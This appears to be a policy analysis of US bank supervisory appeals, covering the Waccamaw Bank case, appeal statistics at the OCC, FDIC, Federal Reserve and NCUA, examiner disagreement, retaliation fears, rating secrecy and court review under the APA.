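In the best-known of the three cases, a member of the Federal Reserve Board partly reversed a decision against Waccamaw Bank in Whiteville, North Carolina, in January 2012. The bank failed less than five months later, which makes the case less useful as a success story. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Failure of Waccamaw Bank* (2015) reconstructed what happened.

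On 22 December 2010, Waccamaw bought a $110 million portfolio of home equity credit lines, paying with $99.3 million in cash and $11.2 million in bad assets. The next day, it received $16.3 million from selling preferred stock. Its supervisor, the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, suspected that money from the first deal had paid for the stock. A bank generally can't count stock as regulatory capital if the bank funded the purchase itself, since the money isn't really new. In June 2011, the Richmond Fed ruled that none of the $16.3 million counted as regulatory capital.

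As a result, Waccamaw had to refile its accounts for March 2011, and its official status fell from well capitalized to undercapitalized. Losses on its real estate loans continued, and by September it was critically undercapitalized. It appealed to a panel on 8 September, to Richmond's president on 1 November, and to the Board on 20 December. It lost the first two appeals, but on the third a Board Governor allowed $8.4 million of the stock sale to count.

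Waccamaw's president, Geoffrey Hopkins, told American Banker (*N.C. Bank Wins Partial Appeal of Fed Edict*) that the bank had shown it did not overpay for the portfolio. It produced valuations from when the deal closed, and its contract required the seller to make up the difference if the portfolio's value fell below a set level. This is only the bank's account, but it suggests that documents about the original deal decided the case. Hopkins also complained about the time and money the appeals took and said the dispute had damaged the bank's reputation.

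The extra capital raised Waccamaw's status by one step, to significantly undercapitalized. By 9 April, further loan losses had wiped out that gain. The state closed the bank on 8 June 2012, which cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $51.1 million. The Inspector General attributed the failure to rapid growth and risky real estate lending that the bank's managers had not controlled.

The appeal concerned how to count the money from one stock sale, and the bank went on losing money on its loans, so its failure doesn't prove that the Governor was wrong. The win gave Waccamaw about ten weeks to raise more capital or find a buyer. An earlier decision would have given it more time, but the losses were so large that it might have failed anyway.

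The Inspector General also found that a senior Richmond official responsible for the disputed ruling had started assembling the first appeal panel. The office concluded that this created the appearance of a conflict of interest but didn't affect the outcome. It recommended barring members of the supervisory team from coordinating any part of an appeal.

The policies also didn't set a standard of review or a burden of proof for the second and third appeals. They didn't specify whether the reviewers could gather new evidence, or whether the bank could see and answer the evidence against it. The Inspector General recommended that the Board settle all four questions, and the head of the Board's supervision division agreed.

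The Federal Reserve's 2020 policy settled most of them, though its general procedures still don't explicitly assign the burden of proof.

Under that policy, Waccamaw might have won sooner, because its first panel would have had to consider the stock sale afresh. But if it had lost there, it would have been much less likely to win at the last stage. The final panel would have asked only whether the first decision was reasonable, and it couldn't have considered the valuations unless they were already in the record.

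## How often banks appeal and how often they win

Very few banks take a dispute as far as Waccamaw did. The fullest counts come from Julie Andersen Hill, a law professor at the University of Alabama (not Travis Hill of the FDIC). In *When Bank Examiners Get It Wrong* (2015), she classified the decisions that the OCC and FDIC had published and used freedom-of-information requests to get records from all four agencies. Her data end in 2012.

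| Agency and level | Period | Cases | Upheld | Bank won fully or partly | Withdrawn or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCC, Ombudsman | 1994–2012 | 157 | 90 | 63 | 4 |
| Federal Reserve, all levels | 2001–2012 | 25 | 17 | 5 | 3 |
| FDIC, all levels | 2005–2012 | 58 | 35 | 5 | 18 |
| FDIC, review committee (SARC) | 1995–2012 | 63 | 53 to 58 | 5 to 10 | 0 |
| NCUA, all levels | 2002–2012 | 142 | 99 | 26 | 17 |
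| NCUA, Supervisory Review Committee | 1995–2012 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Rows for the same agency overlap, so they can't be added together. The FDIC committee's results are given as a range because Hill classifies the same decisions differently in two footnotes.

National banks won much more often than the others. The OCC's Ombudsman reversed the examiners completely in 31 cases and partly in 32, so two banks in five won something and one in five won outright. At the FDIC, banks won something in fewer than one case in ten from 2005 to 2012, and the committee gave no bank a complete win in those years. Both complete wins came earlier in the process, and in one of them the regional office raised the bank's management rating before the Division Director had decided the appeal.

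The Federal Reserve's first panels ruled fully for two banks and partly for two more. Reserve Bank presidents, who heard second appeals at the time, upheld the examiners all six times. Only one bank, presumably Waccamaw, had any success beyond the first panel, when a Board Governor ruled partly in its favor. The NCUA committee reversed only one decision in 18 years, which concerned a $5,000 grant.

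These records have large gaps, especially for the lower levels. The Federal Reserve gave Hill a table describing its decisions but none of the decisions themselves, so she couldn't check the descriptions. The OCC found no records of appeals to Deputy Comptrollers before June 2002, although its published decisions mention several. The NCUA's inspector general found that the agency's committee kept its files in a cardboard box, which one chair handed to the next.

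CAMELS ratings were the most common subject of appeals at every agency, and banks contested the composite and management ratings most often. Among the ratings that national banks appealed, Hill counted 12 ratings of 2, 79 of 3, 32 of 4 and 17 of 5. The large number of 3s fits the consequences of each rating, since a bank loses most when it falls from 2 to 3.

### Appeals per bank

The OCC's Ombudsman decided 21 appeals in 1994, two in 2004 and nine in 2012. Appeals may have been more common early on because disputes had built up before banks had anywhere to take them. Promotion may also have contributed. Samuel Golden, the first Ombudsman, told Hill that he traveled more than 200,000 miles in his first year to explain the process to bankers.

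More recently, the OCC has received about five appeals a year, according to its February 2026 proposal. The number of banks it supervises has fallen almost as steeply as the number of appeals, from 3,602 at the start of 1993 to about 998 when it wrote the proposal. The share of banks that appealed has therefore changed little, from roughly 0.6 percent in 1994, the busiest year of the early period, to 0.5 percent in a typical recent year.

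Appeals at the FDIC have been rarer still. The more than 4,000 banks it supervised filed 56 appeals with Division Directors from 2005 to 2012, an average of seven a year. Figures in the FDIC's 2022 memo on abolishing the first Office of Supervisory Appeals imply one appeal to the committee for every 2,200 examinations. Better Markets counted nine committee decisions between 2021 and 2025, which suggests that little has changed.

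Part of the fall in the FDIC committee's caseload is due to a rule change. Until 2004, a Division Director who ruled against a bank had to forward the appeal to the committee. After that, the appeal went to the committee only if the bank chose to continue, and some banks did not.

Dividing appeals by all banks also understates how common they are relative to the number of banks with reason to complain. In *Noisy Experts?*, Agarwal, Morais and colleagues (2024) studied 13,020 examinations of state-chartered banks from 1998 to early 2020, and 11 percent ended in a composite rating of 3 or worse. If the same share applied to the 1,040 institutions that the OCC supervised in 2024, about 114 would have had poor ratings. The 11 appeals that the OCC received that year would then amount to about 1 per 10 poorly rated institutions, compared with about 1 per 100 of all those it supervised. This is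 only a rough guide, because the sample excluded national banks and included a financial crisis.

### The OCC's recent results

The Ombudsman upheld the examiners in ten of those 11 appeals and split the eleventh. Banks did much worse than Hill's figures would predict. If the examiners had been as likely to win each appeal as they were from 1994 to 2012 (57 percent), they would have won at least ten of 11 only about 2 percent of the time. Either the cases or the way the OCC decides them had probably changed, though a single year is weak evidence of which.

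The OCC blames the lack of a standard of review in its guidance, and Hill's interviews offer some support for that. Golden, who was Ombudsman until 2008, told her that he generally reviewed cases de novo and that he or his staff visited the bank 95 percent of the time. About four-fifths of the OCC decisions in Hill's data date from his tenure. His successor, Larry Hattix, said he deferred to neither side, but he described asking whether examiners had applied the agency's standards properly. He also visited only a minority of banks, which gave him fewer ways to discover examiners' factual errors.

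Results also vary by subject. From 2017 to 2024, banks filed 12 appeals against the OCC's fair-lending referrals and lost all 12, which the OCC treats as a sign that banks have little chance. The agency needs only reason to believe that discrimination occurred to make a referral, so even a bank with a good defense may be unable to show that the agency lacked such a reason.

Banks did somewhat better in disputes over large shared loans. They filed 30 appeals from 2021 to 2024. Panels of examiners from several agencies upheld the original decision in about 80 percent of them, so banks won roughly six at least in part. These disputes concern a single borrower's prospects, so the panel can often work from the same figures as the original examiners. That may make an error easier to demonstrate than in a management rating.

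### Why a fair process could uphold most findings

Banks and supervisors both do a lot of sorting before a case reaches a reviewer, so a low success rate is not by itself strong evidence against the appeals process. It would be if banks appealed a random sample of findings and half of those findings were wrong.

If examiners drop a weak finding at the draft stage, no appeal follows, so the bank's success doesn't appear in any of the counts. NCUA spokesman John Fairbanks used this argument to defend the agency's record, telling CU Times, a trade newspaper, that direct communication between credit unions and examiners often resolves problems before they become formal appeals. This is plausible, but testing it would require a count of the findings that examiners withdrew, and the agency did not give one.

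A bank may also file an appeal that it expects to lose. The OCC estimates that an appeal costs $100,000 and fixing a finding costs $1 million, so a bank that cared only about money would appeal whenever its chance of winning was above 10 percent. If many banks reasoned this way, they would lose most of their appeals even if the panel were fair. Banks that worry about angering their examiners would want better odds, so the appeals filed are presumably a mix of strong and weak cases.

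Banks' success rate also depends on which stage of the process is counted. The FDIC Office of Inspector General's audit *Division of Supervision and Consumer Protection's Supervisory Appeals Process* (2004) covers the agency's first nine years of appeals, when 54 banks filed 64. Of the 38 completed appeals about safety and soundness, the division's Director granted six fully or partly, the committee granted four and denied 24, and the banks withdrew four. Banks won something in one in seven of the cases the committee decided, and in about one in four of all 38.

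The OCC says it can't easily produce a clear success rate for appeals that raise several questions, because the Ombudsman often decides some for the bank and others against it. Suppose Larkmoor appeals its management rating and the classification of two loans. If the reviewer restores the rating but leaves the loan classifications unchanged, Larkmoor has won what it cares about. If the reviewer upgrades one loan but leaves the rating at 3, the appeal has achieved very little. Hill's tables would count both as mixed decisions.

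### Why it could also leave many errors standing

Because of the same sorting, we can't conclude from a low success rate that examiners are usually right, since the rate leaves out the banks that didn't appeal. In a 2010 survey by the Credit Union National Association, which Hill cites, 21 percent of the credit unions that responded had wanted to appeal but hadn't. Most of those feared retaliation, and nearly as many thought an appeal would make no difference. Among credit unions that had concerns about an examination but didn't appeal, more than a third didn't know they could.

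In a 2011 survey of over 1,000 banks by banking trade groups, more than 30 percent were dissatisfied with their latest examination. Hill notes that unhappy institutions may have been more likely to respond to these surveys. A bank can also be unhappy with a correct rating. The surveys are therefore poor evidence of how often examiners make mistakes, though they are good evidence that many more institutions want to appeal than do.

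Research on disagreement between examiners comes closer to measuring mistakes. The ideal test would send several examiners to the same bank separately and compare their ratings. Nobody runs examinations that way, but many state-chartered banks get a different lead examiner from one examination to the next. Agarwal and colleagues used this rotation in three steps:

1. They predicted each bank's composite rating from its capital, earnings, bad loans and other figures, allowing for its state and the date.
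2. They measured how far the actual rating was from the prediction.
3. They averaged those differences for each of 2,272 lead examiners.

A single rating that differs from the prediction doesn't prove much, since the examiner may have learned something that isn't in the figures. But if examiners rotate among similar banks, one examiner shouldn't keep finding hidden problems while colleagues find none. An examiner whose ratings are consistently worse than predicted is probably just strict. The researchers also checked whether strict examiners were being sent to weaker banks, and found no sign that they were.

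They then simulated how differences between examiners would affect a bank that would otherwise be rated 2. At each examination, such a bank had a 4.2 percent chance of receiving a 3 or worse, and a 5.0 percent chance of receiving a 1, because of the examiner it happened to get. By comparison, 6.7 percent of banks rated 2 actually fell to 3 at their next examination, so many of those downgrades may have come from a change of examiner rather than a change at the bank.

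A composite rating one point worse because of a strict examiner led a bank to raise its main capital ratio by 1.8 percentage points within a year and cut its loan growth by 9.7 points. Some of the disagreement between examiners came from management ratings, which carried about half the weight in the composite. Examiners also weighted the other components differently, so two who agreed on all six component ratings could still disagree on the composite.

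The study measures how much examiners disagree with the average of their colleagues, and that average could be too lenient. If one examiner would give a bank a 3 and another would give it a 2, they can't both be right, but the study doesn't identify which one is wrong. Still, 4 or 5 percent is a reasonable figure to try out.

If 5 percent of the OCC's 1,040 institutions had been about to receive a rating one grade too harsh in 2024, 52 banks would have had a good case. There were 11 appeals, and ten failed. The real number of banks with a good case would be somewhat lower, because many small banks are examined only every 18 months. The table shows two very different ways those 52 errors could have led to the results the OCC reported, counting the split decision as one corrected error.

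| | Errors mostly corrected early | Errors mostly left standing |
|---|---|---|
| Draft ratings that are too harsh | 52 | 52 |
| Corrected before the final report | 48 | 0 |
| Appeals by banks with a wrong rating | 1 | 11 |
| Appeals by banks with a correct rating | 10 | 0 |
| Appeals upheld | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong ratings that remain | 3 | 51 |

The system works very well in the first case and hardly at all in the second. The truth is probably somewhere in between, but we can't tell where from the number of appeals and the success rate, because both are the same in either case. An agency could narrow the range by recording how often its examiners change a draft rating after a bank objects. It could also have a second team re-rate a random sample of banks that didn't appeal.

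Even an excellent appeal process would correct only some rating errors, because a bank that receives a 1 when it deserves a 2 has no reason to appeal. If Agarwal and colleagues are right, ratings that are too lenient are slightly more common than ratings that are too harsh. If more appeals succeeded, ratings would therefore be fairer to the banks that appeal but a little more lenient overall.

### What a mistaken reversal would lose

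The evidence suggests that the differences between examiners contain some useful information, which a reviewer would lose by simply moving ratings closer to what a bank's figures predict.

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether the part of a rating that the bank's figures didn't explain could predict how its loans would perform. They looked at loans made before the examination, since a new rating can't change the quality of an existing loan. When examiners gave a worse rating than the figures implied, those loans tended to deteriorate. The examiners' ratings also predicted trouble better than a simple formula using only the bank's figures, so on average the examiners' judgment added information.

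But the examiners who departed furthest from the figures were no better at predicting trouble than their colleagues. Weighting the six component ratings differently also produced a composite that predicted changes in loan performance better than the composites examiners gave. These findings support moderate limits on examiners' judgment, and perhaps a closer look at ratings from examiners who are habitually far from the average. They don't justify reversing a rating merely because it is worse than the figures.

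In *Bank Supervision as Information Production* (2026), Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, which the Federal Reserve rates under a different system from CAMELS. In 25,245 examinations from 2005 to 2023, earlier ratings and financial and market data explained 70 to 80 percent of the variation in ratings. Examiners departed further from the predicted rating when they worked on site, were based nearby, or were rating a company that wasn't publicly traded. Examiners are likely to know more than outsiders in all three situations, so at least some of the unexplained variation must come from private information.

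The same study found that some examiners were persistently tougher than others, so the part of a rating that the model doesn't explain reflects both what examiners know and how tough they usually are. A reviewer who reads only the papers will have trouble separating the two, because much of what an examiner learns in interviews is hard to write down. When ratings were more lenient than the model predicted, bad loans later rose by about 0.1 percentage points, from an average of 1.3 percent. The study didn't cover appeals, but a reviewer who wrongly improves a rating could plausibly have a similar effect.

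Before Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, its examiners had given it a 3 for management and a 2 for each of the other five components. They gave the management rating enough weight to make the composite a 3 as well. On paper, the bank would have had much the same argument as the bank in FDIC case 2023-03, which also had 2s for everything except management. A panel that accepted that argument would have removed one of the few formal warnings about a bank that was about to collapse.

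A reviewer can also reverse a rating for bad reasons. The FDIC Office of Inspector General examined an appeal in which a review panel in Washington recommended a better composite rating because the examination report didn't justify the examiners' rating. The panel never asked for the examiners' working papers, in which the auditors later found information about the bank's allowance for loan losses that would have given the panel a fuller picture of the bank's problems. The panel also considered improvements the bank made after the examination, although FDIC policy forbade it from doing so. The state regulator, which had examined the bank jointly with the FDIC, had written that the original ratings were right.

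The auditors concluded only that the panel hadn't done enough work to know whether the new rating was right. In Hill's tables, a case like this would count as a success for the appeal process. The panel would have done better to send for the working papers, or send the case back for a proper explanation, before changing the grade. That holds even if the examiners deserved to lose for failing to explain themselves, and even if a bank shouldn't have to live with a rating that its own report doesn't support.

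### The OCC's forecast

The OCC expects its proposed Appeals Board and de novo standard to add 50 appeals a year, about ten times the recent average. It started from the credit union survey in which 21 percent had wanted to appeal, accepted that this was probably too high, and assumed that 5 percent of its banks would appeal. It then assumed that banks would win half of the new appeals, reasoning that the reviewers would not favor either side.

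The second assumption doesn't follow, because a reviewer who favors neither side will still uphold 90 percent of findings if 90 percent of the appealed findings are correct. A rate near half would make sense if both sides settled every clear case and only close ones were appealed. But the OCC also expects appeals to become much more attractive, which could just as easily bring in weaker cases.

The proposal's estimated benefit depends heavily on how often banks win. The OCC estimates a net benefit of $19.1 million a year, almost all of it from 25 successful appeals that each save a bank $1 million. If banks won only 20 percent of the new appeals, the share they won completely before the Ombudsman from 1994 to 2012, the net benefit would fall to about $4.4 million, using the OCC's other figures. The proposal would break even at a success rate of about 11 percent. In 2024, banks won one partial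 victory in 11 appeals, or about 9 percent.

The OCC's estimate also counts every reversal as a benefit. If the board wrongly overturned a demand for better controls, the estimate would include the bank's $1 million saving but subtract nothing for the greater risk of failure. Accounting for that risk would require knowing how many reversals were mistaken, which nobody has measured.

The OCC considered that examiners might learn which findings the board would reject and stop making them, which would make success rates even harder to interpret. Banks would then win very few appeals, but the OCC reasons that they would still be better off because they would avoid both the unjustified findings and the cost of fighting them.

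## Fear of retaliation and the secrecy of ratings

The same agency will grade a bank again within 12 or 18 months, whether the bank wins or loses its appeal. Some banks therefore accept findings they believe are wrong, and the confidentiality rules stop them from complaining to almost anyone else.

### How an examiner could get even

As the lawyer Lucas Beirne notes in *Challenging Banking Agency Examination Results* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, examiners have wide discretion over what an examination concentrates on and which weaknesses to write up. He adds that the vast majority of examiners will try to be impartial. But an examiner who wanted to punish Larkmoor, the invented $2 billion bank, wouldn't have to make anything up, because most banks have a few out-of-date policies and some loan files with missing documents. One examiner might mention these in conversation, while another might write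 them up as three matters requiring attention.

The Federal Reserve tells its examiners that a large number of open matters may be a reason for enforcement action, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog, so small criticisms can add up. Each of the three criticisms might be defensible on its own, so Larkmoor would have little to appeal. The OCC and FDIC's joint rule on matters requiring attention should make it harder for examiners at those agencies to use small criticisms this way, but it doesn't limit how many files they read or how severely they judge management.

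Even a moderate fear of retaliation can change whether a bank appeals. By the OCC's figures, an appeal is worth the cost if the chance of winning is above 10 percent. Suppose Larkmoor also thinks there is a one-in-five chance that appealing will lead to another $1 million finding. The expected cost of the appeal rises from $100,000 to $300,000, so Larkmoor now needs a 30 percent chance of winning, which is higher than the rate at which national banks have won outright.

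### More fear than proof

The best evidence of this fear is the 2010 survey of credit unions. Among those that had wanted to appeal but did not, Hill reports, two-thirds said they feared retaliation. That is about 14 percent of all respondents. Many of them must also have thought an appeal was pointless, so it is hard to know how many would have appealed if they had feared retaliation less.

Banks' behavior fits what the credit unions said. Larry Hattix, then the OCC's Ombudsman, estimated that about four in five appeals came directly to him rather than to the Deputy Comptroller in charge of the examiners. Hill suggests that some banks may think retaliation is more likely if they start with the Deputy Comptroller. Banks may also want a more independent or faster decision.

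Documented retaliation is much harder to find. Thirteen of the Ombudsman's 157 decisions up to 2012 involved complaints of unprofessional, abusive or retaliatory conduct by examiners. Hill counts all three together, so the number of banks that claimed retaliation for appealing may be much smaller.

Hattix also told Hill that he had sent a few complaints to the Inspector General for further investigation. Under the OCC's guidance, the Ombudsman does this after finding that retaliation occurred, so these cases may be the closest thing to confirmed retaliation. But Hill doesn't report what the investigators concluded.

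Individual accusations in the press are no more conclusive. An Ohio credit union claimed that an examiner had introduced himself as "The Liquidator", harassed its staff, and retaliated when it appealed its rating. The inspector general dismissed the claims, according to the headline of a 2012 news report that Hill cites. An Arkansas bank blamed a cease-and-desist order on something like personal animosity, which would be serious if true but isn't retaliation for an appeal.

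None of this shows whether retaliation is common or rare, because a bank may not be able to tell a vindictive examiner from a thorough one. A bank that can tell may keep quiet out of the same fear that stops others from appealing.

### What the agencies do about it

Section 309 leaves each agency to decide how to protect appellants from retaliation. The OCC's Ombudsman contacts the bank 60 days after the decision, and again 60 days after its next examination ends, to ask whether it has suffered retaliation. The bank can also complain at any time. The Ombudsman normally finishes an investigation within 30 days, and may recommend that the Comptroller keep the examiners involved in the disputed finding off the bank's next examination.

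The second contact is more useful because examiners have their best opportunity to retaliate at the next examination. No further contact is scheduled, so an examiner who waited one more examination to retaliate would face no routine check.

The FDIC's guidelines treat retaliation as unprofessional conduct that will lead to disciplinary or remedial action. The agency's Ombudsman monitors how examiners treat a bank after it appeals and reports to the board periodically, though the guidelines set no dates for contacting the bank. A bank that suspects retaliation can go to the Regional Director or file a complaint with the Ombudsman, who then works with the Division Director to resolve it. This arrangement is weak because the Regional Director oversees the region's examiners and the Division Director has usually just ruled against the bank.

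According to the Federal Register notice, one commenter asked the FDIC to teach examiners which actions count as retaliation and what the penalties are, and to tell staff about any discipline it imposed. The FDIC kept its existing wording. Publicizing discipline inside the agency would take very little effort, and an examiner who has never heard of a colleague being punished has less reason to take the ban on retaliation seriously.

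The Federal Reserve's Ombudsman also investigates reports of retaliation and contacts banks after their appeals, according to an article on CLS Blue Sky Blog. The article advises banks to have outside lawyers make the difficult arguments for them. That may make the dispute less heated, but Beirne's firm does this kind of work, and examiners will still know that the bank hired the lawyers.

Hill thinks appeals to officials close to the examiners may be the most likely to provoke retaliation. This is a concern at the FDIC and the NCUA, where appeals normally start with such officials. In 2012, the NCUA's ombudsman also chaired its Supervisory Review Committee, so a credit union that wanted to report retaliation in confidence might have had to speak to someone who had just decided its appeal.

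### What the OCC would add

The OCC's February proposal would define retaliation for the first time in its appeal rules. The definition would cover any action that treats a bank differently or more harshly than similar banks because it appealed or tried to resolve a complaint another way, including by talking informally with examiners. The proposal would also bar OCC staff from discouraging a bank from appealing.

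If the new Appeals Board overturned a finding, examiners couldn't later impose a "substantially similar" one based on the same facts. This would stop the crudest form of retaliation, in which examiners repeat the overturned finding. It would protect ratings less, because each examination produces new facts. If Larkmoor won back its 2 for management, examiners couldn't lower it again over the same two late audits, but they could if a third audit was late.

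The Ombudsman would contact banks that appeal one additional time, soon after the decision. It also plans to check in with every bank 30 days after each examination. This may be the most valuable change, because a bank that answers a routine question draws less attention than one that files a complaint. The check-in would also reach banks that had decided not to appeal.

Under the OCC's draft, the Ombudsman would report trends in complaints to the Comptroller, but the public might never see them. The published annual report would have to cover only appeals: their number, subjects and length, and the redacted decisions. The OCC could easily add the number of retaliation complaints and how many it found to be true, which banks need to know to judge whether their fears are justified.

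### Could an agency catch its own staff?

An agency can probably catch an examiner who threatens a bank in an email. Subtle retaliation is much harder to detect because it looks like ordinary strictness, which varies a good deal even among examiners with no grudge.

Harsher treatment after an appeal can also have an innocent explanation. An examiner who has spent weeks defending a rating knows the bank's weak points better and has learned that a reviewer will want documents. At the next examination, that examiner may well read more files and write up more problems. The bank would feel punished, and it might be right that its appeal led to the harsher treatment, even though the examiner meant no harm.

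At the current rate of appeals, statistics won't show whether examiners retaliate. The OCC would receive about 50 appeals in a decade, at roughly five a year. Suppose all 50 banks ended up with a composite rating of 2. At the downgrade rate that Agarwal and colleagues found among state banks, three or four of them would fall to a 3 at their next examination even without retaliation. If retaliation doubled the risk, six or seven would. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, or could arise because banks that appeal are in worse shape than others.

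A better test would have experienced examiners from another region read the next report on each bank that appealed, mixed in with reports on similar banks, without knowing which banks had appealed. If they consistently found the reports on appellants too harsh, the agency would have good reason to investigate. Because so few banks appeal, the test would take little staff time. It would miss cases where an examiner slanted the facts in the report, but it wouldn't depend on a frightened bank coming forward.

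The agency could also change the lead examiner automatically after an appeal. At the OCC, the Ombudsman now has to recommend a change and the Comptroller has to agree, so a bank that wants new examiners more or less has to accuse the old ones. But with automatic changes, a bank could appeal just to get rid of a strict examiner who was right, and the agency would lose some of what the old examiner knew about the bank.

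### What secrecy does to an appeal

Companies in most industries can complain about unfair treatment by a regulator to the newspapers or their member of Congress, but a bank can't do that with its rating. In a 1999 case that Hill describes, a bank appealed its rating and sent copies of the appeal to members of Congress and the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. FDIC examiners cited the bank for disclosing confidential information, and the agency's review committee upheld the citation. In 2012, the NCUA was reported to have banned a director from working with any credit union because he had made a CAMEL rating public.

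The agencies publish ratings for community lending, so banks can discuss appeals of these ratings more freely than appeals of confidential ones, such as management ratings. In 1994, a small bank in northern California won an appeal against a rating of "needs to improve", and its chief executive, Carl Schmitt, praised the OCC's Ombudsman in the trade press.

Secrecy also makes it hard for a bank to show that examiners have treated it inconsistently. Larkmoor may suspect that other $2 billion banks with two-page funding plans received a 2 for management, but those banks can't tell it their ratings. The same problem would arise under the OCC's proposed definition of retaliation, which depends on how the agency treats similar banks. The Ombudsman could make that comparison, but Larkmoor would have to decide without it whether to complain.

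Lawyers and consultants who have worked on many examinations have a better idea of what is normal, though they can't reveal one client's rating to another. This probably favors banks that can afford such advisers. One commenter asked the FDIC to let banks show confidential material to lawyers and other advisers while they decide whether to appeal. The FDIC replied in the Federal Register that its rules already allow this for outside lawyers, but that banks must follow the existing disclosure procedures to share the material with consultants.

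### What the published decisions reveal

Banks learn how an agency has treated other banks mainly from published appeal decisions. When Hill wrote in 2015, the OCC published a summary of each Ombudsman decision, and the FDIC published its committee's decisions with identifying details removed. Readers of either could generally see why the bank thought the examiners were wrong, which rules applied, and how the reviewer reached a decision.

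The Federal Reserve released none of its decisions, and the NCUA blacked out so much of those it gave Hill that the subject of the dispute was often unclear. In one decision, the NCUA had apparently removed its own standard for a poor rating, though it is unclear whom this would protect.

Hill's other main criticism is that no agency published first-stage appeal decisions, which are made by officials such as the FDIC's Division Directors. Outsiders therefore couldn't check whether one division or region was more lenient than another. The FDIC has since promised annual reports covering decisions by both its Division Directors and the Office of Supervisory Appeals. These would help if they include the reasons for decisions, but a bank couldn't learn much about its own case from a table of wins and losses.

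The OCC's draft rule would require the annual report to include the redacted decision for "each decided appeal". That phrase could cover decisions by Deputy Comptrollers as well as those by the Appeals Board, and the final rule should make clear whether it does.

Even a published decision may leave out details another bank needs. Of the 157 OCC summaries Hill studied, at most 43 gave a rough idea of the bank's size or type. If Larkmoor found a decision accepting a short funding plan, it might not know whether the bank had $200 million in assets or $20 billion. Samuel Golden, the first Ombudsman, said removing identifying details occasionally left a summary too vague to describe the appeal properly.

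One commenter wanted the FDIC to withhold any decision that it couldn't make anonymous, but the agency promised only to try to resolve a bank's concerns about the redactions. This seems a reasonable balance, since a right to block publication would let banks hide unfavorable precedents. Giving each bank's size as a broad range would make the decisions more useful without identifying many banks.

### Should the ratings themselves be secret?

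The strongest reason for secrecy is the danger of a bank run. If an agency announced that a bank had a rating of 4, customers with deposits above the insurance limit would have good reason to withdraw their money. The withdrawals could cause the failure that the examiners were trying to prevent.

Secrecy also helps banks and examiners speak freely. A bank's managers may be more willing to discuss a problem if they know it won't appear in the news, and examiners may be more willing to give a deserved 4 if it won't start a panic. If ratings were public, examiners might give more 3s instead, and the ratings would become less informative.

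These arguments are much weaker for appeal decisions that don't name the bank. Hill notes that the OCC and FDIC kept publishing such decisions during the 2008 financial crisis without setting off a run. Hill accepts that secrecy may be justified for examinations themselves, but not everyone agrees. In 2013, North Carolina's credit union regulator and the NCUA disagreed about whether releasing CAMEL ratings was appropriate.

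The case for publishing ratings is that investors and large depositors could price risk better, and outsiders could check whether an agency grades consistently. Outsiders can already estimate part of a rating from a bank's accounts, but they can't see how examiners judged its management.

As a compromise, regulators could publish composite ratings after several years. Researchers and journalists could then see which banks had poor ratings before they failed, and whether supervisors in some regions were stricter than others. Most of the danger of a run would have passed, although an old rating of 4 could still alarm depositors at a bank that had never fully recovered. Delayed publication wouldn't help a bank with a current dispute, because the bank has only 30 or 60 days to appeal.

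For such a bank, anonymous statistics would be more useful. Each year, an agency could publish how many banks of a given size received each management rating, and the most common reasons for a 3. Larkmoor still wouldn't know any other bank's rating, but before deciding whether to appeal, it could see whether a 3 for late audits and a short funding plan was unusual.

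## Review outside the agency by courts, a cross-agency office or a European-style board

A bank that loses its internal appeal can still sue, but a court may never consider whether the rating was right. Members of Congress have proposed an outside reviewer several times since 2011, and in July 2026 the House passed a bill that would create one. The European Central Bank has used a panel of outside experts since 2014, though the panel only gives advice.

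### Two obstacles to a lawsuit

A bank would normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 law that lets people challenge federal agencies' decisions in court. A judge can set aside a decision that is arbitrary or capricious, for example because the agency ignored important evidence or didn't explain its reasoning. But the agency has two arguments that could end the case before the judge looks at any evidence.

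One argument against court review is that the rating isn't final. Courts normally review only final agency actions, which the Supreme Court defined in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) as those that complete the agency's decision-making and have legal consequences. An agency can argue that a rating is just an opinion about a bank's condition, and that any consequences come from later decisions, such as an enforcement order or a refused merger. The bank can reply that some consequences are automatic. For example, if Larkmoor gets a 3 for management, it loses its "well managed" status under the statute.

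The agency may also argue that the rating can't be final while an internal appeal is available. But under the APA, a bank can skip the internal appeal of an otherwise final action unless the agency's rules both require the appeal and suspend the action in the meantime. Ratings normally remain in force during an appeal, so the agencies' reluctance to suspend them may make it easier for banks to sue.

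The other argument against court review is that the law leaves ratings to the agency's discretion. The APA doesn't allow review of such decisions, because a court has no standard to judge them by. The argument is more plausible for a management rating than for a finding that a bank broke a specific law.

### Builders Bank and its rating of 4

In June 2015, the FDIC examined Builders Bank, a $100 million bank in the Chicago area, and gave it a composite rating of 4. The bank thought it deserved a 3 and sued without first appealing to the FDIC's review committee. The district court dismissed the case because it considered ratings a matter of agency discretion.

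The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, revived the case in *Builders Bank v. FDIC* (2017). Judge Frank Easterbrook reasoned that agency discretion and lack of finality are defenses, not limits on a court's power to hear a case, so an agency can lose either one by failing to raise it.

Builders Bank's suit could proceed because the FDIC hadn't argued that the rating wasn't final or that the bank should have appealed internally first. Judge Easterbrook thought a CAMELS rating "does not appear to be a final decision", so the FDIC might have won on that ground. The bank had enough of a stake to sue because the rating affected its insurance premiums. Morgan Lewis (2017) also read the ruling as depending partly on the FDIC's failure to object.

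The FDIC argued that the law gives it discretion to decide how much capital a bank needs. The court assumed this was correct, because the bank didn't dispute it and another appeals court had already said so in *Frontier State Bank v. FDIC* (2012). But capital is only one of the six components of a bank's rating. If examiners gave a bank a 1 for capital and a composite of 4 because of other problems, a court could review those problems without interfering with the FDIC's judgment about capital.

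Easterbrook thought a court could even review part of the capital rating. Suppose the FDIC decides that a bank needs $5 million in capital, and examiners find only $4 million because they counted a $1 million asset as a $1 million debt. The bank really has $6 million. A court couldn't question the $5 million requirement, but it could correct the arithmetic.

The court told the district judge to decide whether Builders Bank was challenging only the other five components, as the bank said, or making a disguised attack on capital requirements, as the FDIC said. The court also left open whether any component besides capital is a matter of agency discretion.

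The second question matters more for most banks, because management is the component they are most likely to dispute. The opinion contains a hint in their favor. In *Frontier*, the court had reviewed findings about management while considering a cease-and-desist order, and Easterbrook saw no reason why a court could review such findings there but not in a lawsuit over a rating. He left the point undecided because neither side had argued it fully.

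Kane, McKay and colleagues called the decision "potentially game-changing" in *Can a Bank Go to Court to Challenge its CAMELS Rating?*, but they answered the title's question with "Maybe", which was about right.

### Four years without an answer

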